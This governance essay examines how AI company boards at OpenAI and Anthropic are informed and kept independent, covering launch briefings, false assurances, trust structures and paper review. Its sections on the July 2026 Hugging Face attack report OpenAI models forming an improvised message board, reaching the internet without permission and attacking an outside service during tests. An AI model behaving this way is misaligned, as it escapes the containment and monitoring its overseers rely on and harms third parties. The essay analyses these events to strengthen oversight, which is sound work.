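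Suppose a safety engineer objects that customers could train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. The product team offers to filter the training examples that customers upload, and the engineer agrees. Because they have settled the disagreement, nothing goes to the board, even if the filter later turns out to be easy to evade. A rule that sends the board all serious written objections, including settled ones, would let directors ask how well anyone had tested the filter.

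A director might ask in August whether the model is safe. Staff could truthfully describe the results from March without mentioning the planned fine-tuning feature, because the director did not know to ask about it. The director may first learn of the feature from the launch announcement.

The more specific list is the most reliable trigger here, and the committee can use the test on the altered copy to judge how cautious to be. It could allow management to offer fine-tuning to 50 vetted businesses without approving each one, and require a new decision before the company opens the feature to everyone or if any altered copy solves more than 70 of the hacking problems.

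## What directors must be told

OpenAI's directors reportedly had an experience like that of the imaginary director who learned of a fine-tuning feature from its launch announcement. Helen Toner, who was on the board when the company launched ChatGPT in November 2022, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the directors heard about the launch through social media and not from the company's leaders, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026).

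The simplest way to keep a board uninformed is to tell it nothing, but there are others. An executive may tell directors that a safety review took place when it did not. Staff may notice a danger and tell nobody senior, or tell managers who don't pass the warning on. A report may also reach the board in a form its members can't understand, or too late to act on.

Most of the public evidence concerns OpenAI, because the lawsuit put its former directors and executives under oath. Boards at other companies may be no better informed.

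### ChatGPT and the missing email

Toner first saw ChatGPT in screenshots on Twitter. Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge, noted that Toner was not surprised because she was used to the board "not being very informed about things" and had come to believe that Altman was not motivated to help it oversee the company. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reported that Toner told the same story in an interview two years before the trial.

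Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Her account agrees with Toner's, although neither witness is neutral. Toner voted to dismiss Altman, and Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him.

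OpenAI's position is that there was little to announce. Altman said in 2024 that ChatGPT was a low-key research preview, that its underlying model had already been available for months, and that nobody had expected the response it got. He also said he had discussed release plans with the board.

This is a fair answer to the charge that the launch was reckless, since customers could already use much the same technology through the API. It doesn't answer as well the complaint that the board was not given notice. ChatGPT was still a release, because it brought the model to people who had never used the API, and one email would have been enough to tell the directors.

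The directors might not have objected, but they would have had the chance to ask what OpenAI would do if its research preview became popular.

### Three disputes about GPT-4

People recounting OpenAI's troubles in 2022 and 2023 tend to confuse three other episodes, all involving the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft.

Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India before the model's public release. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, the joint committee had not approved the test, and Altman did not tell the directors about it. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that the test was among the red flags that led the board to dismiss him. Microsoft bypassed the review, so Altman's part was not telling the board afterwards.

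The second episode is the clearest case of a false assurance to the board. In the winter of 2022, Altman told directors that the joint committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one.

The third concerns a conversation between Altman and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go to the Deployment Safety Board. She checked with Jason Kwon, who headed the department, and said under oath that Altman's statement was not true. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* reports that The New Yorker identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4.

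Tasha McCauley, another director who voted to dismiss Altman, testified that OpenAI's structure depended on leaders who kept the board informed, and that directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to Piedmont Exedra. People sometimes count her as a witness on GPT-4 Turbo, but her reported complaint was broader. It was Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, who contended that day that Altman had released the model without a safety review. His claim goes further than Murati's reported testimony, which was about what Altman told her.

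| Episode | Model | What went wrong, according to the accounts | Who was missing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public launch, November 2022 | ChatGPT, built on an existing model | Management gave no notice | The directors |
| Microsoft's trial in India | GPT-4, before its release | Microsoft did not get the joint committee's approval, and Altman did not report this | The directors |
| Three enhancements, winter 2022 | GPT-4 | Altman said the committee had approved all three, but it had approved one | The directors |
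| Disputed legal advice, 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo, according to The New Yorker | Altman said the lawyers had ruled out the need for review | Murati, an executive |

Altman did not accept the general charge of dishonesty. When Molo asked him in court whether he was completely trustworthy, Altman answered "I believe so", and when Molo said that business associates had called him a liar, he replied that he had heard people say that (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*). The dispute over legal advice could have started with a misunderstanding, since people often hear the answer they want from a lawyer. Murati now runs a competing company, but in 2023 she wanted Altman to stay as chief executive because she feared that OpenAI would fall apart, so her testimony is not simply that of someone who had wanted him gone.

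A board can be misinformed even if nobody means to deceive it. Suppose Murati had believed Altman and a director had then asked her about the review. She would have sincerely said that the lawyers had found it unnecessary. Questioning her further might not have exposed the error, but the director could have checked quickly by asking to see the lawyers' written advice.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified as a paid expert for Musk's side. He said that if Molo's contention were true, a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. That seems right, because a safe outcome would not help directors decide whether to believe the next assurance.

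### What staff knew before the Hugging Face attack

Some people at OpenAI had seen early signs of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The team that noticed the models' improvised message board in late May had also seen models reach the internet without permission. But the leaders who handled the server crash in early July, days before the attack, did not know about the message board or understand how significant it was, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

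If the people in charge of the response did not know, the directors probably did not either. OpenAI has not said when the Safety and Security Committee first heard of any of this. The earliest public evidence of the committee's involvement is the 21 July announcement, in which OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was "regularly briefing" the committee on new controls. Staff had linked their models to the attack only the day before, so either the briefings had already begun for some other reason, or OpenAI was describing briefings it intended to give.

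Three days later a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the committee was overseeing the company's review, but it remains unclear what the committee knew during the eight weeks before the announcement.

Briefings on major releases would not have covered the model that drove most of the attack, because it was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

Other warnings reached executives but seem to have gone no further. Months before the attack, two employees emailed top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). These emails are stronger evidence than most recollections because reporters saw them. A release schedule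 is a poor reason to dismiss a warning about monitoring, though the executives may have had other reasons.

But telling the directors does not guarantee a response. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that, according to five people familiar with OpenAI's security practices, employees took concerns to top leaders and the board, in some cases before ChatGPT existed. One complaint was that anyone with access to the company's code could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Some employees came to think that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

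OpenAI answered that it invests heavily in security, that its recent actions show the programme is working, and that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, tightly controlled stores. In August 2026 an executive reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, which suggests that management by then agreed with at least some of the complaints. If the five people are right, directors had heard some of those complaints years earlier. A board therefore needs to record each serious concern it receives, who must answer it and by when. Without that record, nobody can later tell whether directors were never told about a problem or didn't pay attention to it.

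### Reports that directors cannot use

Sending directors all the data would not help. In a letter to Altman on 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts in other states quoted press reports that OpenAI often ran several evaluations at once, producing so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up. A part-time director would find it even harder.

Summaries can also fail if specialists write them for one another. A weekly report might include the line "unexpected outbound requests from evaluation sandbox via package cache; patched". A security engineer would recognise a possible escape, but a director who runs a bank might reasonably take it for routine maintenance, especially after reading "patched". A usable version would be "A model that we had cut off from the internet got onto it. We have closed the route it used, we do not know whether there are others,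 and we plan to restart the test on Tuesday." From this longer version, a director would learn what happened, what remains uncertain and when the chance to object will pass.

Staff should tell directors how much a test could have missed, because even good prose can't make the test more certain than it is. Toner testified that building AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", and that the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time. A director who hears only that a model "passed review" may imagine something like a car crash test, with a settled procedure and a known margin of error.

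Directors who know AI safety need less explained to them. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until 2024, testified that she was worried when the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. Paul Christiano's appointment partly answers that concern. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that he hoped to bring expertise to the Safety and Security Committee, and that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He should at least recognise an alarming test result if it reaches him.

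Getting this information to directors in time is harder. OpenAI estimated that if its current monitoring had been running on the tests, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That is enough time for an engineer to stop a test but very little for a committee to meet. The signs in late May came about six weeks before the attack, so a monthly report on containment failures would have reached the directors at least once in between. The report would have warned them only if staff had been required to list every case of unauthorised internet access, including the ones they thought unimportant.

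### The letter from three dismissed researchers

In their October 2026 letter to the committee, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni asked OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning readable. They also warned that the way the company had handled their dismissals was making former colleagues afraid to raise concerns. They argued that if people could lose their jobs for behaviour that had been normal a month earlier, everyone who remained would have to guess what was allowed.

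OpenAI gave a different explanation. It accused the three of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It told the Associated Press that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026).

The researchers disputed this. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator investigating the models' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack, and they wrote in their letter that OpenAI was working out its rules for such an investigation as it went along. Balesni had been seeking agreement among companies to keep models' reasoning readable. They wrote that he discussed this with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting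 and had asked the IT department to remove that access. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes. All three denied leaking information to the press about a new, harder-to-monitor model design.

An outsider cannot settle this from the two accounts. OpenAI had good reason to worry about secrets, since that same month federal agents arrested one of its engineers and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. But even if OpenAI is right about why the dismissals happened, the researchers could be right about their effect. Employees who see three colleagues lose their jobs after working closely with outsiders may decide to say less.

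The committee would benefit from knowing whether safety staff now tell it less than they did in September, and it could find out by talking to them without their managers present. It could also support one of the letter's more modest requests, that OpenAI state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. That would protect both the company's secrets and its staff.

### Keeping directors informed

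The easiest remedy is a briefing pack, a short document with the same headings for every launch. It would state who will get the model, what it will let them do that they could not do before, which tests it failed, the safety reviewers' decision in their own words, who objected, and the last date on which directors can act. It would also list incidents since the previous pack.

Fixed headings help because they make omissions visible. An executive who leaves incidents out of an informal talk may have forgotten them, but one who writes "none" under an incidents heading has made a statement that somebody can check. A copy of the joint committee's decision would have shown that it had approved only one of the three GPT-4 enhancements.

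A briefing pack takes some staff time to prepare and requires a few days between its delivery and the launch. It also tends to grow as people add pages to protect themselves, so the board should set a page limit and put the technical reports in an appendix. OpenAI already has much of the material in its Capabilities and Safeguards Reports, and since 2024 management has briefed the committee on safety tests for major releases. OpenAI has not published minimum contents for these briefings or said how far ahead of a launch the committee must receive them.

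Directors also need a direct line to safety staff so that managers can't filter what they hear, and it should be in place before anyone has to go around the chief executive. OpenAI's 2023 plan provided one on paper by sending the safety group's reports to executives and the board at the same time. The best-known informal example is a 52-page memo that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, sent to the independent directors rather than the whole board, as he confirmed in *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever*.

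It would be better for the committee's chair to meet the head of each safety team every month, without executives in the room, so that nobody would need to explain why they had asked to talk. The meetings would take a few hours. The larger drawback is that managers may feel undermined, and staff may start taking ordinary disagreements to directors or treating a director's remark as an instruction. Balesni's account suggests that some OpenAI researchers did speak to board members in 2026, but talks that depend on personal contacts don't give staff a right to be heard.

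Internal auditors could catch false assurances by picking several launches a year and checking whether each required review had happened, who had approved the launch and whether the approval came first. To discover that Microsoft had started a trial without approval, auditors would not need to judge whether GPT-4 was dangerous. They should report to a board committee, because an auditor whose bonus depends on the chief executive will find it hard to write that the chief executive was wrong.

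Auditing takes engineers' time as well as salaries, and gives more people access to secrets. Large listed companies such as Alphabet have internal auditors, mainly for their finances, but outsiders cannot easily tell how far any AI developer uses internal auditors to check model reviews. OpenAI's operating company must have an audit and risk committee, though Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that the committee exists. Altman has publicly promised to give independent evaluators lasting access like that of employees, and the dismissed researchers urged OpenAI to keep that promise. Outside evaluators are less dependent on management than internal auditors, but the company can end their access.

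Part-time directors will also struggle to read the packs and follow up the auditors' findings without help. The agreements behind OpenAI's reorganisation require the operating company to supply the nonprofit with people and resources at no charge, but so far the nonprofit's known hires work on grants and general operations. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the operating company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about who does safety research, so he may not have meant to describe the committee's duties, but this is still an odd description of a nonprofit whose committee can halt a release.

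The nonprofit can easily afford full-time advisers for the committee. At the $1,500 an hour Schizer charged Musk's lawyers, five advisers each working 2,000 hours a year would cost $15 million, less than a hundredth of one per cent of the nonprofit's roughly $200 billion stake in the company. Loyalty is a bigger problem. An analyst on loan from OpenAI who expects to return to a job there has much the same reason to be tactful as any other employee. The committee should be able to hire and dismiss its own staff, who need access to the models and test records so that they don't have to rely on management's summaries.

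None of this helps if employees think speaking up will end their careers. The 15 attorneys general demanded in August that OpenAI make sure nobody suffered for protected whistleblowing, but their letter could not itself set up a reporting channel. A company can let employees report anonymously to a director, forbid retaliation and have someone outside the employee's chain of command investigate. It will spend time on mistaken or spiteful reports, and anonymity makes it harder to ask follow-up questions. But employees who can reach a director have less reason to take their concerns and the company's secrets to outsiders.

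California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, already requires part of this. Large developers must give employees who work on the gravest risks a way to report dangers anonymously inside the company. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and their responses with officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. A quarterly summary is useful for spotting a pattern but too slow for an emergency. A warning that an employee filed in late May 2026 could lawfully have reached OpenAI's directors in late August, more than a month after the attack on Hugging Face. Urgent reports should therefore go to the committee's chair on the day they arrive.

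## Independence and who appoints the overseers

An employee's urgent warning does little good if the committee chair who receives it won't act on it. The chair may owe the seat to the executive accused in the warning, own shares that would fall if the company delayed a launch, or run a business that buys the company's models. A chair with no such ties may still not understand the warning.

### Independent of whom?

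Overseers are independent of management if executives do not choose them, pay them or decide whether they stay. They are independent of investors if they own no shares in the company and shareholders cannot vote them out.

Independence from commercial partners is harder to secure. Firms that supply a developer with computing power can influence it without owning shares, because they can withhold computing power it needs. Finally, overseers have independent judgement if they know enough to assess a model themselves without relying on management's opinion of it.

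An oversight body can have expertise, independence from management or independence from investors without having all three. OpenAI's first safety committee knew the company's models very well, but most of its members worked there. Anthropic's founders can outvote all the other shareholders on most matters, so investors cannot push them into a launch, but two of those founders run the company. A retired judge with no shares and no business interests would have none of these ties, but would need the safety team to explain its test results.

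Expertise and independence can also conflict. Many of the people who best understand the newest models learned about them while working for a developer, and they may still own its shares or have friends on its staff. A board that excludes everyone who has worked for a developer will depend on the organisation's employees to explain the models. It would do better to let such experts join if they sell their shares, and to appoint people from other fields alongside them.

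### Who votes at Anthropic

Anthropic's securities filing of October 2026 divides the company's stock into five classes, and only Class A went on sale to the public.

| Class | Who holds it | What the holders vote on | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, with at most 49.9 per cent of the votes | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
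| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1 per cent of the votes, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of most directors | No |

Founders often keep control when they sell shares to the public. In 2025, 41 per cent of American initial public offerings involved more than one class of stock, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter cited in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Anthropic's structure is unusual because a trust with no financial stake can choose most of the board.

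The founders' single Class F share protects them from other investors, but they are large investors themselves. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, which would be worth roughly $20 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation observers expected in October. The founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which reduces but does not remove the financial temptation.

The founders' Class F share can expire, unlike the trust's share. It disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders in their joint company. Lichtenberg explained that until then, if the founders cannot reach a majority on a question, the share's votes follow the split among Class A shareholders.

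Amazon and Google hold mostly non-voting stock in Anthropic, so they cannot elect a director who favours faster launches, but they have other kinds of influence. In *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Rijo (2026) examined contracts attached to the IPO filing and found that the companies selling Anthropic its computing power also lend it money and buy its shares. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Broadcom has agreed to take up to $42 billion in notes, a form of debt, instead of cash rent for chips.

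If Anthropic's directors held back a model for three months, the company might lose sales and miss a revenue target on which funding for its next computers depends. The contract could therefore affect the directors' vote even if nobody at Google contacted them. Anthropic redacted the revenue targets, so outsiders can't work out how long it could delay a release without missing them.

A partner may also press for caution. According to TweakTown's *Anthropic's CEO confirms he can be fired as CEO*, Amazon called the White House about vulnerabilities in Mythos before the US government issued the June 2026 order that led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If that is right, Amazon, with almost no votes, may have done more to take a model off the market than any public shareholder could.

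### How trustees and directors get their seats

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023 after a year-long search, and the founders took part in the process. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, said the founders' involvement could help preserve the company's mission but also raises questions about the trustees' independence. He called the selection of five people for such a job "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

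Since then the trustees, who serve one-year terms, have chosen their own successors. When announcing one new trustee, Anthropic said they do this "in consultation with Anthropic", so management can give its views but has no vote. That seems reasonable if executives can only point out a conflict of interest, but less so if trustees feel obliged to avoid anyone the executives dislike.

Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, was the only one of the original five trustees still serving in October 2026. Shah heads the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other three trustees at that time were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security. The fifth seat was empty.

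These trustees have impressive careers that do not depend on Anthropic, but none of them is best known for work on AI safety, unlike Paul Christiano, who was in Anthropic's first group of trustees. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI writer Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the trust still looks like a body for good governance and not one for AI safety. Bernanke may be very good at recognising when people in a confident institution are fooling themselves, which is a useful skill here. But Stubbs is probably the only trustee with much experience of judging experimental evidence, which the trustees would need to do if Anthropic's researchers told them that a model had tried to deceive its testers.

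The trust's main power is to elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan held three of those four seats in early October. The fourth had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. Shareholders had elected the other three directors, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi.

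That left the board with three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. If the trust's three directors had wanted to delay a launch and the other three had not, he could have made the decision. The trustees could have prevented this by filling the vacancy. The trust's main purpose is to choose a majority of the board, but the trustees went at least four months without doing so.

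Stock exchange rules normally require a listed company to have independent directors on the committee that handles nominations and governance. Nasdaq exempts a "controlled company", in which a single holder can elect most of the board, and the trust's power makes Anthropic one. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on the committee. An arrangement meant to make the board more independent has thus allowed an executive to join a committee that the usual rules would keep her off. The damage is limited because the committee can't take away the trust's right to choose four directors.

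The board also has a safety and risk committee. In October its members were Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Liddell, a former White House official. The trust appointed both, and neither works for Anthropic. Like the trustees, they would need help to examine the technical evidence.

### What trustees hear about a launch

Anthropic designed the trust to deal with long-range matters rather than to approve launches. One such matter was whether the company's leaders had good reasons to test future models carefully instead of rushing to be first. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it expected the board to make the most consequential decisions, and said directors might have to weigh whether to deploy a particular AI system.

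The 2026 filing follows that plan. Popular AI (2026) noted in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that Anthropic explicitly denies the trust any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. Frazier found nothing in the prospectus that requires management to refer a dangerous launch to the directors. The safety policy's vote on marginal risk is an exception, but the company can change a policy more easily than a charter.

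Anthropic's trustees have a right to advance notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. According to loops, these include transferring a majority of the shares and transferring a sufficiently capable model to somebody else. If Anthropic sold a copy of Claude's weights, the trustees should be told beforehand. An ordinary API launch does not transfer the model, so the charter does not clearly entitle them to notice of one.

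In practice, the trustees may hear much more. Defenders of the trust have written that the company gives trustees its reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before releasing the model, and consults them about changes to its safety policy. The reports give the trustees time to object, but they do not give them a vote.

### The limited release of Mythos

The best-known example of the trustees' influence is the limited release of Claude Mythos in April 2026. The Financial Times reported that trustees had encouraged it.

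The newspaper's account does not establish whether the trustees' encouragement changed the decision. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, recalled that Anthropic had at first considered Mythos too dangerous to release, so executives and trustees probably wanted much the same thing. The executives may have been undecided until the trustees spoke, in which case the trustees changed the outcome, or they may have already made up their minds and welcomed the support.

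If Dario Amodei had wanted to sell Mythos to everyone in April, the trustees could have argued with him. If he had persisted, they could have asked the directors they had elected to stop him, or replaced those directors with people who would. That would have taken time, and the directors would still have had to agree among themselves. A body with an approval right could have blocked the sale by withholding its consent.

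Advice from Anthropic's trustees carries more weight than advice from an ordinary advisory board, because the trustees can change the company's board if executives ignore them too often. Axon's ethics advisers could resign, but they could not choose the directors who employed its chief executive.

On 9 June, Anthropic released its first Mythos-class model to the public. By then the company had a commercial reason to sell the model widely as well as a safety reason to restrict it. An account of what the trustees advised before that launch, and whether anyone disagreed with them, would be better evidence of their influence than their support for caution in April.

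### Is the trust too weak?

Soon after Anthropic announced the trust, critics questioned whether it had any real power. Their main worry was a "failsafe" that let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic had not published the trust agreement, so outsiders could not check how large the majority had to be or which shareholders could form it. Some critics suspected that the agreement would plainly show that the trustees were powerless.

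Anthropic defended the failsafe by arguing that the trust was an experiment. Few people design a new institution correctly the first time, and a bad design might become permanent if only the trustees could approve changes. The company made the required majority rise with the trust's power, so that the trust would become harder to undo as the stakes grew.

The size of that majority depended on which shares counted. According to an automated fact check in Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, one of the two routes to overruling the trustees had a 75 per cent threshold until November 2025. The calculation excluded non-voting preferred stock and the trust's own shares, so investors without votes could not have helped to overrule the trustees by that route, however much they had invested.

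Defenders also replied that the trust would be extremely difficult to change and that critics had misunderstood its purpose. They see it as a backstop, meant to keep the company from drifting towards its shareholders' interests as the money involved grows and new leaders arrive. It could therefore be worth having even if it did nothing visible for years.

On 7 October 2026, loops was still urging Anthropic to publish the trust agreement. In the company's charter at that time, loops found nothing that let other shareholders override the trust, so any such rule had to be in the agreement. Anthropic filed the agreement with its prospectus on 26 October.

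Critics feared that investors could remove the trust. Under the new structure, ordinary investors have little chance of doing so because they hold a minority of the general votes. But Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them, which gives critics a new concern. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described the employees' stock a month earlier as a planned source of tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues.

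The trust is therefore a fairly strong check on investors but a much weaker one on the founders. That may suit people who trust the founders more than the stock market, and the founders have so far given them some reason to. It is less reassuring to anyone who worries that the founders might launch something too soon. The main obstacle to overruling the trust is the need for employees' consent, but employees own shares in the company and work for the founders. According to Rijo, employees who leave to work for a rival, even in protest, lose their voting stock.

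Mowshowitz expects the trust to matter more once enough founders have left. Its trustees would then choose most directors without a founders' majority beside them. KSL reported that the board will also then divide into three groups serving three-year terms. This makes it harder for anyone to take over the seats the trust does not fill.

### OpenAI's overlapping boards

The OpenAI Foundation has a stronger legal position than Anthropic's trust, since it can replace all of the company's directors and its safety committee can halt a release. But nearly all the people who would use these powers also sit on the company's board.

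In October 2025 the Foundation had eight directors: Bret Taylor (the chair), Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Zico Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman. All but Kolter also sat on the company's board, according to Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI Foundation*. David Vélez and Robin Vince later joined both boards, and Christiano joined the Foundation's. If nobody has left, the nonprofit has eleven directors, nine of whom also sit on the board of the company it is supposed to control.

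If the company's board backed a launch that the Foundation ought to stop, replacing the company's directors would take the votes of six of the Foundation's eleven directors. Kolter and Christiano would need four more votes from people who had just attended the company's meeting and perhaps supported the launch there. They would be asking these colleagues to admit a mistake and, in some cases, to vote themselves off the company's board.

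Overlap between the nonprofit and company boards lets directors see the company's budgets and plans, while a completely separate nonprofit board might know only what the company chose to send. Kolter's role as an observer is a good compromise, because he can hear the company board's discussions without having to defend its decisions. OpenAI could extend the same arrangement to more directors without making them less informed.

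Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law expert, told Stokel-Walker that the 2025 settlement protects the public better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. She still worried about directors who serve on both boards, because "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". A sceptic interviewed by Fortune (2026) doubted that the Foundation's veto over safety matters would make a huge difference. He also thought OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to loosen the agreement if its structure got in the way of selling shares to the public.

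Several of OpenAI's directors run other companies, including Vélez, Vince and Taylor, who is chief executive of the AI company Sierra. They are independent of OpenAI's management in the usual sense, since they don't need its salary, and they know how to question an executive. But if a director's company buys OpenAI's models, a delayed release may hurt it, and if the company competes with OpenAI, seeing an unreleased model may help it. A director in that position should tell the other directors and abstain from the vote.

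Anthropic has had a similar problem. Kreps resigned from its board in May, and loops presumed that the reason was a conflict of interest. The resignation removed the conflict but left the trust one director short.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

Christiano joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee in September 2026. He founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems in line with human interests, and had been a senior adviser at the US government's centre for AI standards. He used to work at OpenAI. He was also one of the first trustees at Anthropic, so he has now helped oversee both companies.

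The agreements behind OpenAI's reorganisation require a second director, in addition to Kolter, who sits only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI appears to have met this requirement by appointing Christiano. The OpenAI Foundation described him in its announcement as a non-voting observer at the company, which is also Kolter's position. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards, and he would not count if he were a full director of both, but the Foundation is the better source on its own appointment.

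OpenAI has met the requirement with the smallest number of directors allowed, Kolter and Christiano, who cannot win a vote of the full eleven-member board on their own. They have more weight on the Safety and Security Committee. If its other members are still D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, Kolter and Christiano need the support of only one of those three for a majority. This is a good reason to give the committee, and not only the full board, the power to halt a launch. However, boards can normally change who sits on their committees, so even this majority depends partly on directors outside the committee.

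Christiano may contribute mainly his judgement. He and Kolter give the committee two members who can read a technical report and ask what the tests might have missed. As a former employee, Christiano may have friends at OpenAI and some loyalty to it. But someone chosen only to reassure investors would be unlikely to begin, as he did, with a public warning about the whole industry, including OpenAI.

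### What happened when OpenAI's board used its power

The OpenAI board's dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023 tested whether a board's formal power could survive opposition from nearly everyone else. The directors had an unusually strong legal position. They could dismiss the chief executive, investors could not vote them out, and they had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. TIME pointed out that Altman himself had helped to design this structure.

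OpenAI's directors could not make anyone work for the company after they removed Altman. The company was worth more than $80 billion, and many of the employees who threatened to leave for Microsoft, its main investor, held equity that would have collapsed in value if they had gone. Microsoft and several venture capitalists also pressed for Altman's return, and the directors agreed to it within five days.

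The directors kept their legal power throughout, and no court or shareholder vote overturned the dismissal. They gave way because the staff would otherwise have left. The directors were formally independent of investors, but the company depended on a partner that could hire its staff away, and the staff had financial reasons to want the old leadership back.

This is strong evidence that formal power can fail, but the case was extreme. Stokel-Walker noted that an independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety. The directors had given staff no examples of Altman's alleged lack of candour. Employees might have accepted the dismissal if the board had documented a danger, but without that they had little reason to accept the sudden loss of a popular leader and, quite possibly, of their savings.

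Delaying one model is far easier for staff and investors to accept. Nobody loses a job over a three-week delay, and the shares will probably recover. Kolter testified that nobody pushed back when his committee used its authority, which suggests that OpenAI's staff and investors can tolerate at least small interventions. In 2026 some of OpenAI's own researchers were asking its overseers for more caution, so a committee that explained its reasons might have the support of many employees.

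Anthropic's general counsel was among those who thought during OpenAI's crisis that OpenAI's structure had badly backfired, according to TIME. Dario Amodei has since said that the trust could remove him as chief executive through its power over the board. On paper, the trustees could do this by filling any vacant seat, making sure that their four directors agreed, and having them vote him out.

The trustees would then face much the same opposition as OpenAI's directors did. The other founders might side with Amodei, partners might reconsider their funding, and employees might worry about their shares. The trustees' position would be harder, though, because Anthropic's employees could help the founders overrule the trust by voting, without having to threaten to resign as OpenAI's did. Trustees who expect a serious dispute with the founders therefore need the staff to understand their reasons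 before it starts.

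## Reviewing research papers before publication

Disputes over AI companies' boards have mostly been about chief executives and launches. Research papers get less attention, although a company cannot withdraw the information once it is published. DeepMind still publishes hundreds of papers a year, according to the blogger Joshua Berkowitz, and no board could read them all. To catch the few dangerous ones, a company needs a review procedure that starts with the researchers and clears almost all papers quickly.

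### From questionnaire to appeal

*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, 2023) reviews how biologists, computer security experts and nuclear scientists handle dangerous information, and makes a detailed proposal. To see how it would work, suppose researchers at an AI company have found a cheap way to remove the safety training from any downloadable model. Other developers would want to know about the weakness so that they can fix it, but so would people who want a model to help them commit crimes.

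Authors first fill in a questionnaire in which they suppose that their paper has caused a catastrophe, such as 1,000 deaths or $1 billion in losses, and explain what might have happened. If the story is at all plausible, they should consider other ways of sharing the work. They also assess whether the paper would speed up the race to build powerful AI, how much it would help careless labs, and what would happen if every lab published this kind of work. Finally, they propose what to release, when, how and to whom.

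Wasil and colleagues worried that authors who had spent a year on a paper would be good at finding reasons to publish it, and that researchers would treat the form as a formality. They encouraged authors to approach the reviewers before starting a project, when the plan is still easy to change.

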